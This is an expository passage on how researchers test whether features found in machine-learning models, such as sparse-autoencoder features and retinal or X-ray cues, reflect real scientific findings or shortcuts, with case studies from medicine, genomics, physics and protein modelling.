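Researchers name an item by looking at the inputs that activate it most, but the name can cover more than the item responds to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each item in another language model's dictionary. Of 1,347 items that were easy to interpret, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts and 23 to at most a fifth. The failures came from the items rather than the new texts, since human judges found 79% of the texts that had failed indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real examples. Most items responded reliably. But an item named "harmful requests" may respond to only some harmful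 requests, and researchers could not tell this from its top examples.

A correlation becomes a finding about the object only after researchers measure the feature without the model, show that it still separates the categories in objects collected in another way, and rule out other explanations for the link. Until then, they have learned only about the model and its data. Even a pattern that helps a model classify new photographs, as non-robust features that people can't see do, may reveal little about what distinguishes a dog from other animals.

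### Sex from the eye and race from an X-ray

In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning* (2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The network could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had examined such photographs for decades without knowing that they showed a person's sex.

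Yamashita and colleagues (2020) later found part of the explanation. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans to Determine Sex of Individuals*, they measured colour, the shape of the optic disc and the course of the blood vessels in 112 healthy eyes. A simple formula based on these measurements predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.78.

*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Özturan and colleagues, 2023) reports all four steps. The researchers trained a network to recognise sex, studied pictures of what influenced it, and wrote down 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine of these appeared in a second dataset, and five of the nine in a third. In male eyes, the visible vessels were longer, had more nodes and branches, and covered more of one quadrant, and the area around the optic disc was darker. Ophthalmologists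 who had performed at chance level improved significantly after learning these signs.

The five differences are therefore real features of the photographs, and people can use them, but their cause is less clear. Men's eyes are slightly longer on average, which changes how much of the retina a camera captures, so the optics could explain some of the extra vessel length. Nobody has shown that the known differences are enough to produce an AUC of 0.97.

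Race is harder to interpret. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 across datasets, although doctors cannot identify race from these images. The researchers tested the obvious explanations, but body mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave 0.61. The networks still did well on X-rays filtered so heavily that people could no longer recognise the anatomy.

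*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays and mitigating these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias* (Lotter, 2024) found that technical choices in taking and processing the X-rays affected the networks' predictions, partly because these choices differed between racial groups in the datasets. Some of what looked like a hidden property of the body therefore came from how hospitals had imaged people. How much of the signal remains after removing such differences is still unknown. Self-reported race is a social category, so the chest has no defining property for a network to find, only features that correlate with the label in a particular place and time.

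### Genes that vary together

Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models of the cell, each trained on records of which genes were active in about 30 million individual cells. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained autoencoders on every layer of both models and obtained 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT.

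For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether biological databases grouped unusually many of them together. Depending on the layer, 45% to 59% of Geneformer's features and 29% to 34% of scGPT's had at least one match. For example, one Geneformer feature responds to genes that cells use when they divide.

One would expect such matches from a model that had learned only which genes tend to be active together, because genes with a shared job often are. But this doesn't show which gene controls which. Suppose gene A switches on genes B and C, and the activity of each is A's activity plus independent random variation as large as A's own. Across many cells, B and C will have a correlation of 0.5, although neither affects the other. A and B will have a correlation of 0.71, which would be the same if B controlled A. Records of undisturbed cells can't separate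 these cases without further assumptions. An experiment can, because turning down A lowers both B and C, whereas turning down B leaves C unchanged.

Kendiukhov used data from such an experiment, in which biologists had turned down one gene at a time in a line of leukaemia cells. The genes included 48 regulators, whose proteins switch other genes on or off. Kendiukhov gave Geneformer the data from the altered cells and recorded which features changed compared with normal cells. If the model had learned what a regulator controls, the features linked to that regulator's known targets should be the ones that changed.

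Of the 100 genes tested, 92 changed at least one feature, so the model usually responded. But the changes matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 regulators. The first autoencoder had learned from leukaemia cells alone, so Kendiukhov trained others on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells. The best of the four layers tested then matched 5 of 48, or about 10%, far below the study's goal of 30%.

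None of the three regulators that matched in the first test were among the five that matched in the second. If the model had learned what a few regulators do, at least some should have matched both times, so several of these matches may be luck.

The test could also have missed real knowledge. It used only 20 altered cells for each gene, and an average of between two and three features changed out of about 4,600, which left little to compare with a list of targets. The database of known targets is incomplete, and Kendiukhov did not run this test on scGPT. He attributes the failure to Geneformer rather than the autoencoders, but the second test only makes it less likely that the choice of cells caused the failure. A different way of extracting features might find more.

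Geneformer does use the features the autoencoders found. When Kendiukhov switched off 50 of them one at a time, the model's output typically changed 2.4 times as much for genes in the matching biological group as for other genes. A feature can therefore have a sensible name and affect the model's predictions without representing what controls what in the cell.

### An Alzheimer's marker in blood

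In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported a possible new sign of Alzheimer's disease, which it had found by examining a model called Pleiades. The company Prima Mente had trained Pleiades on human DNA and the chemical marks attached to it, as *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and Prima Mente had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's from these fragments in a group of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

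According to Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the researchers expected the chemical marks to matter most, because earlier work had linked them to the disease. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and traced most of the performance to nine features. All nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

A cell winds its DNA around protein spools, with about 147 DNA letters on each spool, or 167 including the linking stretch. The lengths of DNA fragments therefore carry information about how the DNA was packed and how the cell died. This explains why length could be informative, but not why Alzheimer's would change it.

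Goodfire then tested the idea without Pleiades. The researchers calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidates. They kept the 11 that a selection procedure chose in at least 90 of 100 random resamples of the 81 people. They then built a simple formula from those 11 and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

| Measurements in the formula | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
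|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Chemical marks | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than guessing on people the researchers had not used to choose it. But its interval reaches almost down to 0.5, and the rows' intervals overlap so much that their order could change in a larger study. Resampling also gives limited protection against chance findings, because every resample comes from the same 81 people. A chance difference between those patients and those controls will tend to show up in many of the resamples.

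Blood handling is a possible confounder. If a tube stands too long before processing, white blood cells burst and release long pieces of DNA into the sample, so a difference in handling between patients and controls would look like a difference in disease. Goodfire reduced this risk by ranking the measurements within each person. The patients and controls in the first group were also similar in age and sex. Staff collected the second group's samples differently, so a fault in the first collection is less likely to explain the whole result.

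The formula scored 0.51 on a set of people tested for Parkinson's disease. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the formula detects Alzheimer's specifically, not brain disease in general. That may be right, but a formula that worked poorly on most new datasets would give the same result.

Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The company's research post makes a more limited claim, describing an early proof of concept and acknowledging that fragment length may reflect the disease or merely something that goes along with it. The post's description fits the evidence better. Examining Pleiades gave researchers a good reason to study fragment length in Alzheimer's, and larger studies were under way.

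### A repeat pattern with no known function

In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that agents running its model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters and asked them to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent was examining the DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noted a repeating pattern visible "by eye". Before reporting the pattern, it counted the repeats, compared them with systems biologists already knew, and searched published research.

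The arrangement has an enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes, but lacks the genes that normally accompany CRISPR. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that a conventional search would have missed it, because such searches sort DNA by features that someone chose beforehand. They also looked inside the model and attribute the observation to internal signals that respond to repeated DNA.

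This finding is easier to check than fragment length, because anyone can look up the sequences and count the repeats. Anthropic's scientists also found that the virus transcribes the repeats into distinct short RNAs, which made up as much as 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection in one published dataset. They had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs. The system's function was unknown in early October, and Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) still described it as unknown after an update on 28 October.

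Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR partly supports this view. Japanese researchers reported its repeats in 1987, and an experiment first showed that they help bacteria resist viruses in 2007. But that experiment depended on someone having noticed the repeats.

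The origin of the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had worked on the system for four years and had given Claude important findings, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026). Mestre regarded Anthropic's result as essentially the same as the Copenhagen team's unpublished one and wondered whether Claude had learned from the conversations. Anthropic denied this, saying that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not read them, according to the reporting behind The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). According to Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought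 it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

The dispute bears on who deserves credit and how much the agents did alone, and public evidence settles neither question. The dispute does not cast doubt on the repeats. If the two groups found them independently, that is further reason to think the pattern is real.

### Testing a candidate feature

A model can supply thousands of candidate features, and some will match a label by chance. If researchers test 512 useless features and accept each one that passes a 5% significance test, they should expect about 26 false discoveries. If the 2,478 measurements of fragment length were all useless, the expected number would be about 124.

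Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a method called knockoffs to limit the share of false discoveries. The candidates were the 512 most active autoencoder features in a small language model, and the label was whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative. Each feature gets an artificial copy, its knockoff, which is correlated with the other features just as the original is but has no link of its own to the label. A classifier then uses the originals and the copies together. For each feature,

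W = |weight of the original| − |weight of its copy|

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least some margin t therefore estimates how many useless ones win by at least t. The method chooses the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed it. To keep the ratio below 0.1, at most 11 features can have lost by that margin. On average over many such studies, at most 10% of the selected features should be false.

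This guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the originals. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a bell-shaped distribution, although some of the features were inactive on most sentences. The paper also treats the other 383 features as noise, but a feature can miss the threshold because its signal is weak or because another feature carries the same information.

False-discovery control removes flukes but not shortcuts. Black velvet would pass because it predicts gold in the museum's photographs. Researchers can also use the same methods to search a dataset for shortcuts deliberately. To detect a shortcut in a new finding, they need an independent sample in which the suspected confounder is different, such as blood from a clinic with its own staff and storage. The sample also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. With 25 people, the confidence interval for fragment length was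 0.39 wide. Its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing it to 0.10 would take nearly 400 people.

The remaining check is to change the feature experimentally. Changing it inside the model shows whether the model uses it, though the result can be surprising. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs*, Haque, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) studied models that write antibody sequences. Standard autoencoders found features that closely tracked biological properties, such as which gene segment an antibody came from, but strengthening one of these features didn't necessarily make the model write antibodies with that property. Another kind of autoencoder found features that did steer the model but were harder to interpret.

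To learn about the world, researchers have to change the physical virus or blood sample. They could delete the repeats from a virus and see whether it still infects bacteria normally. They could divide a blood sample in two, leave one half standing for a day, and see whether the halves get different Alzheimer's scores. If they do, the score depends partly on how the sample was handled.

Testing a diagnostic marker often requires changing the cause, because changing the marker would not produce the disease. Shortening someone's DNA fragments would not give them Alzheimer's, just as a dark streak does not make a mineral pyrite. Researchers would have to induce or slow the disease process in animals or cultured cells and check whether the fragment lengths change with it.

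## How can reliance on the wrong features be found before use?

An evaluator can search a model's data for correlated cues, score the model separately on different groups of cases, locate the evidence it uses, and test the model on data from an independent source. The checks that need fewer resources come first, because their results help the evaluator decide what to test later. Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, ran all four checks on six networks that sort MRI images of the brain into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". The images came from a public collection of 7,216.

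### Search the data for correlated cues

This check does not need a trained model, because the evaluator looks for anything besides the object that differs between the categories, starting with where the pictures came from. The brain collection combines three older datasets, and Asare traced the images to them where possible. One dataset supplied 391 of the 400 test images without a tumour but only 96 of the 1,200 with one. A network could therefore learn the look of that dataset instead of that of a healthy brain.

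The search should also cover test images that are copies of training images, because a network can get these right from memory. Of the 1,600 test images, 36% had a near-duplicate among the training images, and others showed patients whose scans were also in the training set. On the 773 images left after removing both groups, the networks scored 90.3% to 91.7%, compared with 94.5% to 95.6% on the full test set. Part of this drop may have occurred because the filter also removed nearly all the images from one of the easiest sources.

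Visual cues are harder to find, because few datasets have labels for beaches or shadows. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, automate the search with a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP's internal representation of ImageNet pictures. Its dictionary contains visual concepts such as a turtle's shell or sand. For each concept and category, they use CLIP to score how well a picture matches the category's name, and then compute

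alignment = ½ × (score of whole picture / score with concept covered + score with only the concept visible / score of whole picture)

In an invented example, a picture of a sea turtle scores 0.30. It scores 0.20 with the shell covered and 0.27 with only the shell visible, so the shell's alignment is ½ × (0.30/0.20 + 0.27/0.30) = 1.2. Covering the sand leaves the score at 0.30, and the sand alone scores 0.15, so the sand's alignment is ½ × (0.30/0.30 + 0.15/0.30) = 0.75. ConceptScope counts concepts with unusually high alignment as part of the object. It flags any other concept that is unusually strong in the category's pictures.

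Using the method, Choi and Lim found that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater. They also tested it on datasets with known cues, measuring how many of the ten pictures it retrieved for a cue contained that cue. On NICO++, the hardest of these datasets, 73% to 74% did, compared with 60% to 67% for the next best method. It scored 100% on Waterbirds and on the CelebA faces, but so did two older methods.

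ConceptScope may miss a shortcut that CLIP has also learned. If CLIP needed sand to recognise a leatherback, covering the sand would lower CLIP's score for the turtle, and ConceptScope could count sand as part of the turtle. Even when ConceptScope correctly finds a shortcut in the data, a model trained on that data may not use it.

### Score subgroups separately

Average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut when most test cases fit the shortcut. Suppose 95% of cases fit it and a model gets 98% of them right, but it gets only 40% right of the 5% that don't fit. Its average is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 40% = 95.1%. A second model that gets 94% right in both groups has a lower average, so a benchmark that uses average accuracy would rank it below the first. Worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group has the lowest score, reverses the ranking because the second model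 scores 94% and the first scores 40%.

Small groups make the measure imprecise. A random test set of 1,000 cases would contain about 50 from the small group, so the 40% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. To reduce the margin to 5 points, the evaluator would need about 370 cases from that group. It would be better to collect these deliberately.

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise blond hair using pictures of 4,975 blond women, 4,975 men with other hair colours, 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. A rule that used sex alone would be right on 99.5% of these pictures. On a test set balanced by sex, one network had an average accuracy of 68.5% and an accuracy of 20.8% on its worst group.

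ConceptScope can sort the pictures in an ordinary test set without group labels, using how strongly each picture shows the object and its usual context. Choi and Lim tested 34 ImageNet networks on pictures grouped this way. Accuracy was highest when both the object and the context were strong, lower when only the object was, and lowest when only the context was.

A low score for one group doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, because that group's cases may be harder to classify or less accurately labelled. The six brain networks scored at least 98.4% on test images from one source and 80.2% to 85.5% on those from another. But the collection's curator had questioned the second source's labels, so some of the apparent errors may be correct answers. Equal scores are reassuring only about the groups that the evaluator compared.

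### Locate the evidence the model uses

Removing an image or swapping it for another patient's, as researchers did with chest X-rays, can show whether a model uses the picture at all. To find out which part it uses, researchers often make a heat map, which marks the pixels with the most influence on the answer. The simplest kind is based on the gradient, which is how much a category's score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If a model computes its score as 3 × x1 + 0.1 × x2, where x1 and x2 are the brightness of two pixels, the gradients are 3 and 0.1, so the map marks the first pixel thirty times as strongly. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, measures the influence of regions in a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through the network.

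In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. They also compared maps from networks trained on correct labels with maps from networks trained on shuffled labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A map can therefore outline a bird neatly even if the network cannot recognise birds.

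Later papers questioned the conclusions about particular methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed. The paper concludes that passing may be too weak a requirement to tell good methods from bad ones. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the model. Neither paper disputes that a useful map has to depend on the model.

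A map can pass the randomisation test and still be a poor guide to where the tumour is. Asare's Grad-CAM maps of brain scans passed, because they changed when the weights were randomised. But with every network and method Asare used, the map's brightest point lay inside the tumour in at most 25.5% of the images. In three of the networks, 33% to 42% of the Grad-CAM heat was in the outer tenth of the image, which is mostly background.

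Covering parts of the image gave a different result from the heat maps. With the brain blacked out, the six networks scored 25.8% to 39.9%, where guessing gives 25%. With the background blacked out, they lost at most 1.3 points. So the networks evidently depended on the brain region. This is better evidence than a heat map, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut, because the sharpness or contrast typical of one dataset would still be visible in the brain region.

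### Compare the maps of several models

Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, replaces the inspection of single heat maps with a statistical comparison. It needs three networks: the one under audit, a reference trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected shortcut, such as a person's sex. The evaluator divides each heat map into regions, ranks the regions by their average heat, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. This gives one ranking for each network. The main measure is a partial correlation,

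r = (a − b × c) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

where a is the correlation between the audited network's ranking and the sex network's, b is the correlation between the audited network's and the reference's, and c is the correlation between the sex network's and the reference's. If a is 0.8 and both b and c are 0.5, r is 0.55 / 0.75 = 0.73, so the audited network shares something with the sex network that the reference does not explain. If a is only 0.25, r is zero.

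For networks trained on heavily skewed data, r was between 0.76 and 0.97 on faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. As Achara and colleagues added more people who broke the pattern, r fell to about zero for X-rays and below zero for faces. A simpler test, checking only whether sex could be read from a network's internal features, would have been misleading. Sex was almost as easy to read from a face network trained on balanced data (an AUC of 0.97) as from one trained on skewed data (0.98), although the first network relied on it much less.

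The researchers then reduced the influence of the flagged regions inside the networks and increased that of regions relevant to the task. On faces, worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8% in one network and from 17.2% to 38.0% in another. Making the same adjustments in the wrong places gave no consistent gain, so OSCAR had found regions that affected accuracy. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose by 4 points in one network and fell by 1 point in the other, perhaps because signs of a patient's sex are spread across the image.

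OSCAR averages over all the images, so it can miss shortcuts that occur in only some of them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes a separate map for each image and sorts the maps into recurring patterns, usually eight. It found several distinct patterns in each of five datasets. In chest X-rays, the shortcut patterns lay around the shadow of the breasts or below the lungs, while the patterns relevant to the task lay in the lungs. The ten faces most typical of one pattern included nine men and eight people with blond hair, and nine of the ten were misclassified.

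An evaluator can use these patterns to decide where to look first. The researchers learned the patterns and their error rates from half of the test images, then used them to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained much more than 20% of the errors. Covering regions of the image confirmed some of the maps. On Waterbirds, covering the task regions lowered one network's accuracy by 26.5 points and covering random regions lowered it by 8.7, while covering the shortcut regions raised it by 1.3. On skin lesions, covering random regions reduced the same type of network's performance slightly more than covering the task regions did, so the maps are not equally reliable across datasets.

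Both methods require the evaluator to name the suspected attribute and have labels for it. *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a method for sound recordings that requires neither. It finds the moments that most influence a classifier, uses six AI models to describe them in words, and keeps descriptions that recur across recordings and models. When a classifier had learned to recognise applause partly by the laughter that accompanied it, the method returned "laughter". It clearly exposed three of four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, wind behind birdsong, it returned only "continuous sound", which a person would have to interpret by listening.

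### Test on an independent source

An outside dataset is useful only if it is independent of the original data. Asare used BDNeuro-MRI, a set of 5,941 brain images that supposedly came from a hospital in Bangladesh. A pixel comparison showed that 72% of them were near-copies of images in the collection used to develop the six networks. Asare tested the networks on the other 1,675.

| Network | Validation accuracy | Internal test | Outside images | Heat in outer tenth of image |
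|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 98.4% | 95.3% | 95.0% | 32.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-Tiny | 98.4% | 95.0% | 93.1% | 3.9% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 99.1% | 95.6% | 93.0% | 0.5% |
| DINOv2-L | 98.5% | 94.8% | 92.7% | 41.5% |
| Swin-V2-S | 98.6% | 94.5% | 86.0% | 0.8% |
| MedSigLIP-448 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 77.6% | 35.2% |

On the internal test, no two networks differed by more than chance could explain, after correction for the number of comparisons. On the outside images, 12 of the 15 pairs did, and the best and worst networks were 17 points apart. If the near-copies had been kept and every network had done equally well on them, the gap would have been about 5 points.

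Engineers choosing a model by validation accuracy, its score on images held back from training for this purpose, would have picked MedSigLIP, which was pretrained on medical images. It did worst on the outside images, where it labelled 22% of tumours "no tumour", compared with about 2% on the internal test. ViT-L/16, which tied for the lowest validation score, did best. The heat maps did not predict performance on the outside images either. ViT-L/16 had a third of its heat near the border, while Swin-V2-S, which lost more than 8 points, had almost none there. Combining the networks helped only when they were not weighted by validation score. Weighting them that way gave MedSigLIP 71% of the weight and produced a score of 78.3%, while a plain average of all six scored 95.0%.

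MedSigLIP could have failed without relying on a shortcut. Its average AUC, which does not depend on the cut-offs between categories, fell only from 0.985 to 0.981, so it could still tell the categories apart and may mainly have needed new cut-offs. But Asare suggests that it had picked up more features specific to the source datasets, which would fit the finding that its internal features best predicted an image's source. Asare also trained each network only once. Another copy of MedSigLIP might have done better, as separately trained copies of one ImageNet network varied widely on pixelated pictures. ViT-L/16's success doesn't guarantee that it would do well at the next hospital.

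### Use physics to choose the test

Outside data usually differ from the training data in many ways at once, which makes a drop in performance hard to explain. Someone who understands how a scanner forms an image can change one condition at a time. Soliman (2026) did this in *Beyond Benchmarks* for a model that finds lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer, in CT scans. The test used 21 scans with 126 nodules that at least three radiologists had marked.

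Soliman simulated a lower X-ray dose and thicker slices, two changes that hospitals often make. A lower dose makes the image noisier. Noise is proportional to 1/√dose, so a quarter of the dose doubles the noise. This noise is as likely to brighten a point as to darken it, so it leaves the average brightness of a nodule unchanged. Thicker slices average the nodule with the tissue above and below it. A nodule 3 mm thick fills 60% of a 5 mm slice, so it loses about 40% of its contrast with the surrounding lung.

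| Condition | Nodules found, out of 126 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original scans | 57 | 45.2% |
| Half the dose | 53 | 42.1% |
| A quarter of the dose | 52 | 41.3% |
| 3 mm slices | 52 | 41.3% |
| 5 mm slices | 33 | 26.2% |

The large drop with 5 mm slices is expected from the physics, and it appeared at every confidence threshold Soliman tried. Thick slices also make nodules harder for radiologists to see, so the drop does not indicate a shortcut. But a hospital can still learn from it which scans it should not give to this model. The smaller drops amount to four or five nodules and could be due to chance.

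The study is a pilot with one model, which found only 45% of the nodules at baseline. This is puzzling because, although Soliman describes the scans as external, they came from the same collection as LUNA16, the model's training set. The low figure may point to a problem with the set-up, but the approach does not depend on it. Researchers also used a known mechanism or state to decide what should change the answer when they mutated a drug's binding pocket and when they applied the inductive bias probe.

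### Cues that nobody looks for

All these methods find only cues that someone thought to look for or that vary in the data at hand. ConceptScope cannot find a cue that CLIP does not represent, and an outside dataset exposes only cues that behave differently there. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal cues planted in training data to a user who did not know what they were. The explanations were ineffective, especially for cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also sometimes highlighted a cue that the model did not use.

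*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It measures this by comparing explanations of models that have learned a shortcut with explanations of models that have not. This is a fair test of an explanation method, but an evaluator looking for an unknown shortcut has no model that is known to be free of it.

Testing on outside data would also fail to reveal that a model recognises pneumothorax by the chest tubes used to treat it. To find this, evaluators would have to score untreated patients separately, and they would think to do so only if they knew how doctors treat the condition.

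## What does building in scientific knowledge add?

An evaluator who knows how doctors treat a pneumothorax can choose a better test. Engineers can also use such knowledge earlier, when they design or train the system, by building it into the network's calculations, the labels, the traits the system uses to decide, or the weight given to different groups of examples during training.

### Laws inside the network

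Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly, but its force predictions followed no single law. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) recovered the law of gravitation from a network with two of Newton's other laws built in. They used NASA's data on 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals, training the network on the first 30 years and testing it on the last three.

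For each pair of bodies, the network takes the displacement between them and outputs a vector that plays the role of a force. By Newton's third law, the force on the second body is equal and opposite to the force on the first, so the network computes it only once. It then adds up the forces on each body and applies the second law:

acceleration = total force / mass

Each body has one number in place of a supplied mass, and training adjusts these numbers along with the rest of the network.

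Newton's third law makes it possible to learn the masses. Without it, the network could double a planet's mass and all the forces on it and still predict the same accelerations. The law requires the planet's pull on its moons to double too, which would contradict the moons' recorded motion.

Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the network's forces, and the best-scoring formula was Newton's law of gravitation. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average. After the researchers put the formula into the network and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted after several months. The method could not accurately estimate the masses of Mercury or Venus, which have no moons and hardly affect the other bodies.

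The researchers say they could recover the law only because they had built in Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry. They also limited the formula search to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, made it favour short formulas, and gave it the distance between the bodies as an input. The experiment shows that a network can help find a missing part of a theory when people provide the rest. It is not a controlled comparison with the transformer, which had to learn from positions in many different solar systems. A looser restriction can also help. Liu and colleagues' network encoded forces better when it could use only two past positions.

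### Physical limits on a predicted structure

Engineers can also apply physical rules to a model that they have already trained. In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling* (2025), Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues describe Boltz steering, which adjusts a structure while a co-folding model removes the noise from it step by step. Steering aims for a different distribution of structures:

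p_target(x) ∝ p(x) × e^(−λE(x))

Here x is an arrangement of atoms, p(x) is the probability the trained model gives it, E(x) is a penalty for breaking physical rules, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to".

The penalty is zero for any arrangement that follows the rules. For example, two atoms in separate molecules should be no closer than 0.725 times the sum of their radii. Carbon has a radius of about 1.7 ångströms, so the limit for two carbon atoms is about 2.5 ångströms, and a pair 2.0 ångströms apart adds about 0.5 to the penalty. Other terms cover bond lengths, bond angles and mirror-image arrangements. At each step, the program shifts several candidate structures towards a lower penalty. At every third step, it also favours the candidates that have improved most.

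Steering raised the share of Boltz-1's top-ranked poses that passed a set of physical checks from 43% to 97%. However, the checks cover nearly the same rules that steering enforces, so this mainly confirms that the method works as intended. Accuracy stayed about the same, so removing impossible structures evidently did little to help the model find where a ligand binds.

This is understandable because the penalty has no term for electric charge or for the attraction between a ligand and its pocket. It would discourage the model from placing ATP on top of the bulky rings in a mutated pocket, but it would not change if someone reversed ATP's charges. A ligand can also satisfy every rule while sitting in the wrong place. When Zhang and colleagues used the steered model, Boltz-1x, 55 of its 253 top-ranked ligands were more than 5 ångströms from their true position. *Reliability of AI Methods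 in Drug Discovery* notes that steering also takes more memory and time.

### Labels based on the tree of life

Training with ordinary category labels penalises a model as much for confusing two species of finch as for confusing a finch with a shark. The species-recognition model *BioCLIP* (2023) instead learned to match each picture with the organism's full classification, from kingdom to species. Related species share most of the words in these labels, so the model learns to represent them similarly. This also helps it recognise species not in its training data.

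*BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) extended this training to 214 million pictures of about 952,000 kinds of organism. The model became better at naming species and also learned things that are not in the labels. Its representations order Darwin's finches by beak size and separate freshwater fish from other fish. On five tasks other than naming familiar species, such as predicting traits and habitats, it averaged 57.5%, compared with 42.7% for CLIP and 47.3% for DINOv2.

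The taxonomy may account for only a small part of this gain. When the researchers trained on a smaller collection with scientific names alone, performance on a fish habitat task fell by 1.3%. That drop probably understates the value of taxonomy, because a scientific name includes the genus. The amount of data clearly mattered. After training on only a million pictures with the full labels, the model did worse on a test of animal attributes than the CLIP model it started from, and it improved steadily as the researchers added more pictures.

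Labels based on ancestry are less useful when the categories don't differ in ancestry. A healthy tomato leaf and a diseased one, for example, have the same classification. On PlantVillage, a benchmark of plant diseases, BioCLIP 2 scored 25.1% without any examples, while SigLIP, a general model, scored 28.5%. The taxonomy also needed a lot of cleaning. Of the roughly 1.36 million classifications they had collected, the researchers removed 407,000, including synonyms and provisional names.

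### Deciding through named traits

A concept bottleneck model works like an identification key. One network scores a picture for each trait on a list, such as black wings, and a second network uses those scores to predict the species. Training penalises errors in both the traits and the species. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) explains that people can also correct the traits. For example, a radiologist who notices bone spurs can mark them as present, and the model then updates its diagnosis.

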